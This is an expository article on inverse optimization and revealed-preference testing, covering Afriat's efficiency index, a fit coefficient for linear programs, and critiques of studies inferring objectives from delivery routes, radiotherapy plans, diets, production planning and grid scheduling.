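### Do the choices fit any objective?

Economists can test whether someone's purchases are consistent with a fixed utility function without assuming its form. Suppose apples cost £2 and loaves £1, and a shopper spends £10 on four apples and two loaves. When the prices are swapped, they spend £10 on two apples and four loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only £8. If the shopper always prefers having more, each choice implies that they strictly prefer the basket they chose to the other, so no fixed utility function is consistent with both choices.

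In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that contradictions of this kind, including longer cycles, are the only ones possible. If a finite set of purchases contains none, some increasing, concave utility function explains all of them. This is equivalent to finding a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜᵀ(xₛ − xₜ),

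where xₜ is the basket and pₜ the prices. Here uₜ is the utility of the basket and λₜ is the multiplier on the budget, or the value of an extra pound. In the example, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, so no positive multipliers work. The requirement that more is better matters, because a constant utility function would explain any purchases at all, just as θ = 0 does.

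Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. We count a basket as rejected only if it would have cost no more than a share e of the budget, and the index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. An index of 1 means there are no contradictions. The shopper's index is 0.8, so a single utility function can explain the choices if we allow the shopper to waste up to 20% of each budget.

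A low index shows that the model is wrong somewhere, but it doesn't identify the error. The shopper may have chosen badly, changed tastes, or bought for different people. A high index can also be weak evidence of optimization. If someone's income doubles every year while prices stay the same, and they spend all of it, their choices can never contradict each other. Even with the two budgets above, a shopper who picked a random point on each budget line would pass the test eight times out of nine. Before relying on a high index, we therefore need to know how often random choices would pass.

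### Measuring fit in a linear program

For linear programs, Chan and colleagues propose a goodness-of-fit measure called the coefficient of complementarity, ρ, which resembles R² in regression. Babier and colleagues extend it to several decisions. It compares the error of the best-fitting objective with the average error of m simple alternatives, each of which is the normal of one of the m constraints:

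ρ = 1 − (error of the best fit) / (average error of the m alternatives).

ρ is between 0 and 1. For the schedule (5.5, 4), the distances to the four constraints are 0.35, 0.5, 5.5 and 4. The smallest is 0.35 and the average is 2.59, so ρ = 0.86. For (3, 4), which is deeper inside the feasible set, ρ is 0.30.

Every decision on the boundary has ρ = 1, so a single schedule of (6, 4), (0, 10) or even (0, 0) fits perfectly. Just as R² never falls when a model gains explanatory variables, ρ never falls when it gains decision variables. Chan and colleagues therefore use ρ to compare models that place different restrictions on the objective. If an analyst restricts θ in advance and the fit remains good, that supports the restriction more than a good fit without it would.

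The test is harder to pass with several decisions, but a wrong objective can still get a perfect score. For example, one student chooses (6, 4) on most days and (0, 10) when the course is especially interesting. Both schedules fill the ten-hour day, so θ = (1, 1), which gives work and study equal weight, fits them exactly and ρ = 1. But the student values work more than study on most days and study more than work on the others.

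Testing the model on new decisions would expose this mistake if the new situations were different enough. On a Saturday, when each paid hour uses two hours of the day, θ = (1, 1) predicts that the student will always study, but a student with θ = (5, 1) would work. However, no such test can distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions in every situation. For example, if someone shops from a dietician's list, their purchases may have an efficiency index of 1 and a fitted utility function may predict every future basket, but the goals it describes could be the dietician's.

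## What have studies of real decisions recovered?

Inverse optimization has predicted real decisions well in several fields, but a good prediction doesn't show that the inferred objective is the person's own. Five studies differ in how far they tested whether it is. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023) learned how delivery drivers order their stops. *Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Cancer Therapy* (Chan, Craig and colleagues, 2014) inferred how clinicians balance competing goals in radiotherapy. Ahmadi and colleagues applied their pooled estimator to women's food records. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied production planners at the chemical company Dow. *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally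 Robust Optimization* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tried to infer how cautious a power grid operator is, but a computer program made the decisions in its tests.

| Application | Who made the decisions | Number of decisions | What the researchers took as given | How they tested the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery routes | Experienced Amazon drivers in five US cities | 6,112 routes for fitting, 3,072 for testing | The stops, and one visit to each zone | Predicting new routes |
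| Radiotherapy | Clinicians treating prostate cancer | One treatment per inverse problem | The possible treatments and a short list of goals | Reproducing the treatment |
| Diets | 243 women with hypertension and diabetes or prediabetes | 460 days of food | Nutrient limits | No test of the objective |
| Production plans | Several planners at one plant | 50 plans for fitting, 20 for testing | The scheduling rules and seven possible costs | Predicting new plans and asking an expert planner |
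| Grid schedules | A computer program | 48 hourly schedules | Everything except the level of caution | Comparing the result with the level they had assigned |

### Predicting routes and treatments

In 2021 Amazon released thousands of delivery routes and invited researchers to predict how experienced drivers would order their stops. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues later grouped the stops in these data into zones, small planning areas defined by Amazon. They assumed that a driver visits each zone once and minimizes the total cost of moving between zones, and they used straight-line distances as the starting costs. Their algorithm takes one recorded route at a time and compares it with the best route under a slightly altered version of the current costs. It then lowers the cost of moves that only the driver made and raises the cost of moves that only the model made.

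Amazon's score measures how much a predicted route differs from the driver's, so lower is better. A general version of the method scored 0.0535, which would have ranked 11th against the 48 finalists. The researchers then noticed from the zones' labels that drivers usually finished one group of labels before starting the next, and that consecutive zones usually had adjacent labels. They added fixed penalties for breaking these patterns, changed the algorithm somewhat, and reached 0.0302, which would have ranked second. The starting distances were so small that a penalty of 1 easily outweighed them. With only a fifth of the training routes, the method still scored 0.0334, so the penalties, rather than the learned costs, probably account for much of the accuracy.

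The model still put about 32% of zones in the wrong position. This measure is strict, since a driver who leaves the first zone until last puts every zone out of position. Amazon's score penalizes misplaced zones less when they are close together.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues interpret a higher learned cost as a weaker preference for that move, but the predictions can't confirm this. A driver might follow the order of the labels because it is convenient, which would be a goal, or because someone loaded the van in that order, which would be a constraint. Both would lead to the same routes until the loading changed. The learned costs also depend on the starting guess. When the algorithm started with equal costs instead of distances, the same training routes produced a model that predicted less well.

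In radiotherapy, planners want to give the tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it. Their software minimizes a weighted sum of several objectives, and inverse optimization tries to find the weights from past treatments. A real treatment may not be optimal for any weights, because another treatment would have lowered every unwanted dose. Chan, Craig and colleagues therefore look for weights that make the treatment nearly optimal. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) extends this to curved objectives, using weights that preserve the balance between them. For example, if a treatment gives the bladder a dose of 33 and the rectum a dose of 44, but doses of 30 and 40 were possible, the analyst could use weights that make the second treatment optimal, because the doses have the same ratio.

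According to the survey by Chan and colleagues, simple linear models with a few inferred weights could recreate treatments that planners had designed with complex, non-convex models and many objectives. The result is useful for automating treatment planning, but it is also a clear case of prediction without recovery, because the fitted model produced much the same treatments while minimizing a different function from the original software.

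*Objective Selection for Cancer Treatment* (2019), by Ajayi, Lee and Schaefer, also infers which goals to include, using past prostate cancer treatments to choose a small set. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the learned objectives closely represent clinicians' hidden preferences, based on a comparison of dose-volume curves, which show how much of each organ receives at least a given dose. This comparison can show that the model reproduces the treatments clinicians chose, but it can't rule out other priorities that would have led to the same doses.

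Often the user only needs predictions. The survey also describes models that infer how much electricity customers value each additional unit of power. These models forecast demand better than standard statistical methods on both simulated and real data, and a retailer can submit the inferred values directly as a bid in the electricity market. It matters little to the retailer whether customers actually think about the value of each additional unit.

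### When the analyst sets the limits

The women in the diet study were aged 51 to 75 and had reported what they ate over one or two days for a US national health survey in 2015–2016. Ahmadi and colleagues sorted the foods into 38 groups. They took the nutrient limits from DASH, a diet for lowering blood pressure, and adjusted them to 1,600 kilocalories a day.

No woman's average day met these limits. Median saturated fat was 21.2 grams, about twice the limit of 10.7, and 90% of the recorded days fell short of the potassium goal. If the women had been aiming for the best diet within the limits and missing it only by random error, we would expect their intake to fall on both sides of each limit about equally often. The limits describe what a dietitian would recommend, and there is little reason to think the women were following them.

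The method can still find the allowed diet closest to each woman's own. Ahmadi and colleagues state that this is a projection, not a recovery of a diet the women had in mind. The recommended diet removes a median of 53% of the servings each woman recorded. Every projected diet is optimal for some objective, but that objective depends on the limits as well as on the woman.

Suppose someone eats three servings of salted snacks and one of fruit, or (3, 1). If the analyst allows at most two servings of snacks, the nearest allowed diet is (2, 1). This diet is optimal for θ = (1, 0), so the person seems to care only about snacks. If the analyst instead allows three servings in total, the nearest allowed diet is (2.5, 0.5), which is optimal for θ = (1, 1), so the person seems to value snacks and fruit equally. If the analyst allows ten servings in total, the same diet of (3, 1) is strictly inside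 the limit and fits only θ = (0, 0), unless the analyst moves it to some other boundary.

The same thing happens with the survey data. Under the DASH-based limits, the sodium limit was active in 34% of the projected diets and the fibre minimum in 22%. Under another published set of nutrient ranges, both were active for every woman. The normal of the sodium limit is an objective that favours more sodium, and the normal of the fibre minimum favours less fibre. Changing the limits therefore added these objectives to most of the women's compatible sets.

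Some of the other limits came from the records. The researchers capped each food group at the 95th percentile of servings on the days when women ate it, and set the cap to zero for two groups that nobody ate. These caps keep the recommendations realistic, but they also mean that a food group nobody ate is modeled as one nobody could have eaten. An analyst studying preferences would lose the evidence from rejected options.

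The projected diets also varied a lot from day to day. For the 217 women with two recorded days, the researchers repeated the calculation for each day. The two days led to the same set of active nutrient limits for only 14% of the women.

A missing limit can also mislead an analyst. In the radiotherapy example, suppose a treatment can reach the tumour only if 2B + R is at least 100, where B and R are the doses to the bladder and rectum. A clinician who minimizes a weighted sum of the two doses chooses B = 30 and R = 40. If there are no other limits, the weight on the bladder must be twice the weight on the rectum. But if the clinic has an unwritten rule that R can't exceed 40, the bladder's weight could be twice the rectum's or any larger multiple, and the rectum's weight could even be zero.

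### Asking the planners

Dixit and colleagues compared the inferred objective with a decision-maker's own account. The plant they studied makes eight products in a fixed, repeating cycle, and planners decide how much of each to make in each cycle. The researchers took the scheduling rules as known, which is more reasonable here than in the diet study because the rules describe physical equipment and established business practice.

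They assumed that the planners minimize a weighted sum of seven costs: the cost of holding stock, four penalties for having too little or too much stock at the start or end of a production run, a penalty for cycles of unusual length, and a penalty for gaps in production. The researchers inferred the weights by minimizing the suboptimality loss. The model with all seven costs predicted stock levels in the test plans better than a model with only the five stock-related costs, which did better than one with only the holding cost.

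They then turned their results into 11 statements and discussed them with an expert planner.

| Statement drawn from the model | Planner's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Planners don't directly consider holding costs | True |
| 2. Avoiding too little stock matters more than avoiding too much | True |
| 3. Stock at the end of a run matters more than at the start | False |
| 4. Consistent cycle lengths are important | True |
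| 5. Planners strongly want to reduce downtime | True |
| 6. Planners carefully balance avoiding gaps against stock targets | False |
| 7. Planners care less about the later part of a plan | True |
| 8. Avoiding low stock matters more early in a plan | True |
| 9. Consistent cycle lengths matter more later in a plan | True |
| 10. Stock at the start of a run matters more than at the end | True |
| 11. Planners focus on some products more than others | True |

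Nine out of 11 is encouraging, but it overstates the evidence. Statement 10 is the reverse of statement 3, so the planner's answer to one determines the other. Statement 7 came from the pattern of prediction errors, not the weights. Several of the others, such as wanting to reduce downtime, would probably be true of planners at most factories. The list of possible costs came from an interview with a planner, so the model could only give weight to goals already mentioned there. The planner also judged only the direction of each claim, so we still don't know whether the ratio between any two weights is right.

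Statement 3, one of the two false statements, got the order of two goals backwards. It came from a model whose weights stay the same throughout the plan. When the researchers divided the plan into four periods and let the weights differ between them, the order reversed and agreed with the planner's. The planner's reason was that the end of a run is easier to change later, because planners revise the plan regularly. The first model could not represent this because its weights could not change over the plan.

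Statement 6 came from a weight on production gaps that was lower than the planner's account would suggest. The planner said they almost never leave the plant idle on purpose, but the records contain a few short gaps. Dixit and colleagues suggest that something outside the model may have caused them. Suppose a breakdown forces a gap that, according to the model, the planner could have filled by adding 5 to the stock penalties. The recorded plan is then optimal only if the penalty for a gap is at most 5, however much the planner dislikes idle time, so a constraint missing from the model looks like a weak preference for avoiding gaps.

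Beliefs can distort the weights in a similar way. In the most detailed model, the weights also differ between products. A high penalty for low stock could mean that a product is important, or that its forecasts are usually too low and planners keep extra stock to compensate. Dixit and colleagues don't know whether the product weights match the company's real priorities, and they avoid drawing conclusions about particular products.

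Statements about multipliers could be a sharper check than statements about general priorities. If the working student told us that an eleventh free hour would be worth 2 to them and a seventh hour of paid work would be worth 1, we could work out from a single day that θ = (3, 2). The survey by Chan and colleagues describes something similar in North American electricity markets. Market operators publish prices that are the multipliers of their scheduling problem, and researchers have used these prices and the schedules to infer hidden limits on the network.

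### Recovering an objective that researchers assigned

If researchers choose the objective themselves, they can check exactly how well a method recovers it. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues did this in a separate simulation with 200 customers and 15 vehicles, using real driving times as the true costs. Their method outperformed two alternatives, but a solver had produced the routes, so they were all close to optimal by design.

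Li and colleagues assigned a grid operator a level of caution instead of a set of weights. The operator schedules generators as cheaply as possible while keeping the flow on power lines within limits. Forecasts of demand and renewable generation are never exact, so the operator guards against every probability distribution of forecast errors within a Wasserstein distance ε of the distribution of past errors. A larger ε means more caution. Because ε appears in a constraint, the inverse problem is to recover part of the constraints when the objective is known.

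The researchers used a model of the New York grid with 335 generators and forecast errors based on actual data. They set ε to 1 for January and 0.5 for August, computed the schedules, and recovered the correct value from them in all 48 runs, which shows that the calculation works when the model is exactly right. They did not use the schedules that New York's operators actually chose, and they acknowledge that operators have not widely adopted this kind of optimization.

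Even then, the method can fail to recover ε. On a small test grid, it recovered every value tested from 0 to 0.2. Above about 0.40, the operator is already guarding against every possible distribution, so raising ε further doesn't change the schedule and the method can't recover its value. Recovery also failed when the researchers tripled the capacity of the lines, which made the risk constraint inactive, and when they used 15 or fewer past errors. In each of these cases, the method returned the highest value it was allowed to, so the user can at least tell that something is wrong.

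We would get no such warning if we were wrong about the rest of the constraint. In a simplified version with one power line and no bound on the size of future errors, the operator must leave a margin equal to the average of the worst 5% of past errors plus ε/0.05. If past errors are spread evenly between −10 and 10 megawatts, that average is 9.5, and a margin of 11.5 implies ε = 0.1. But if the operator actually uses the worst 10%, the average is 9 and the second term is ε/0.1, so the same margin implies ε = 0.25. Li and colleagues assume that the observer knows this percentage. For a real operator, we would have to learn it from something other than the schedule.
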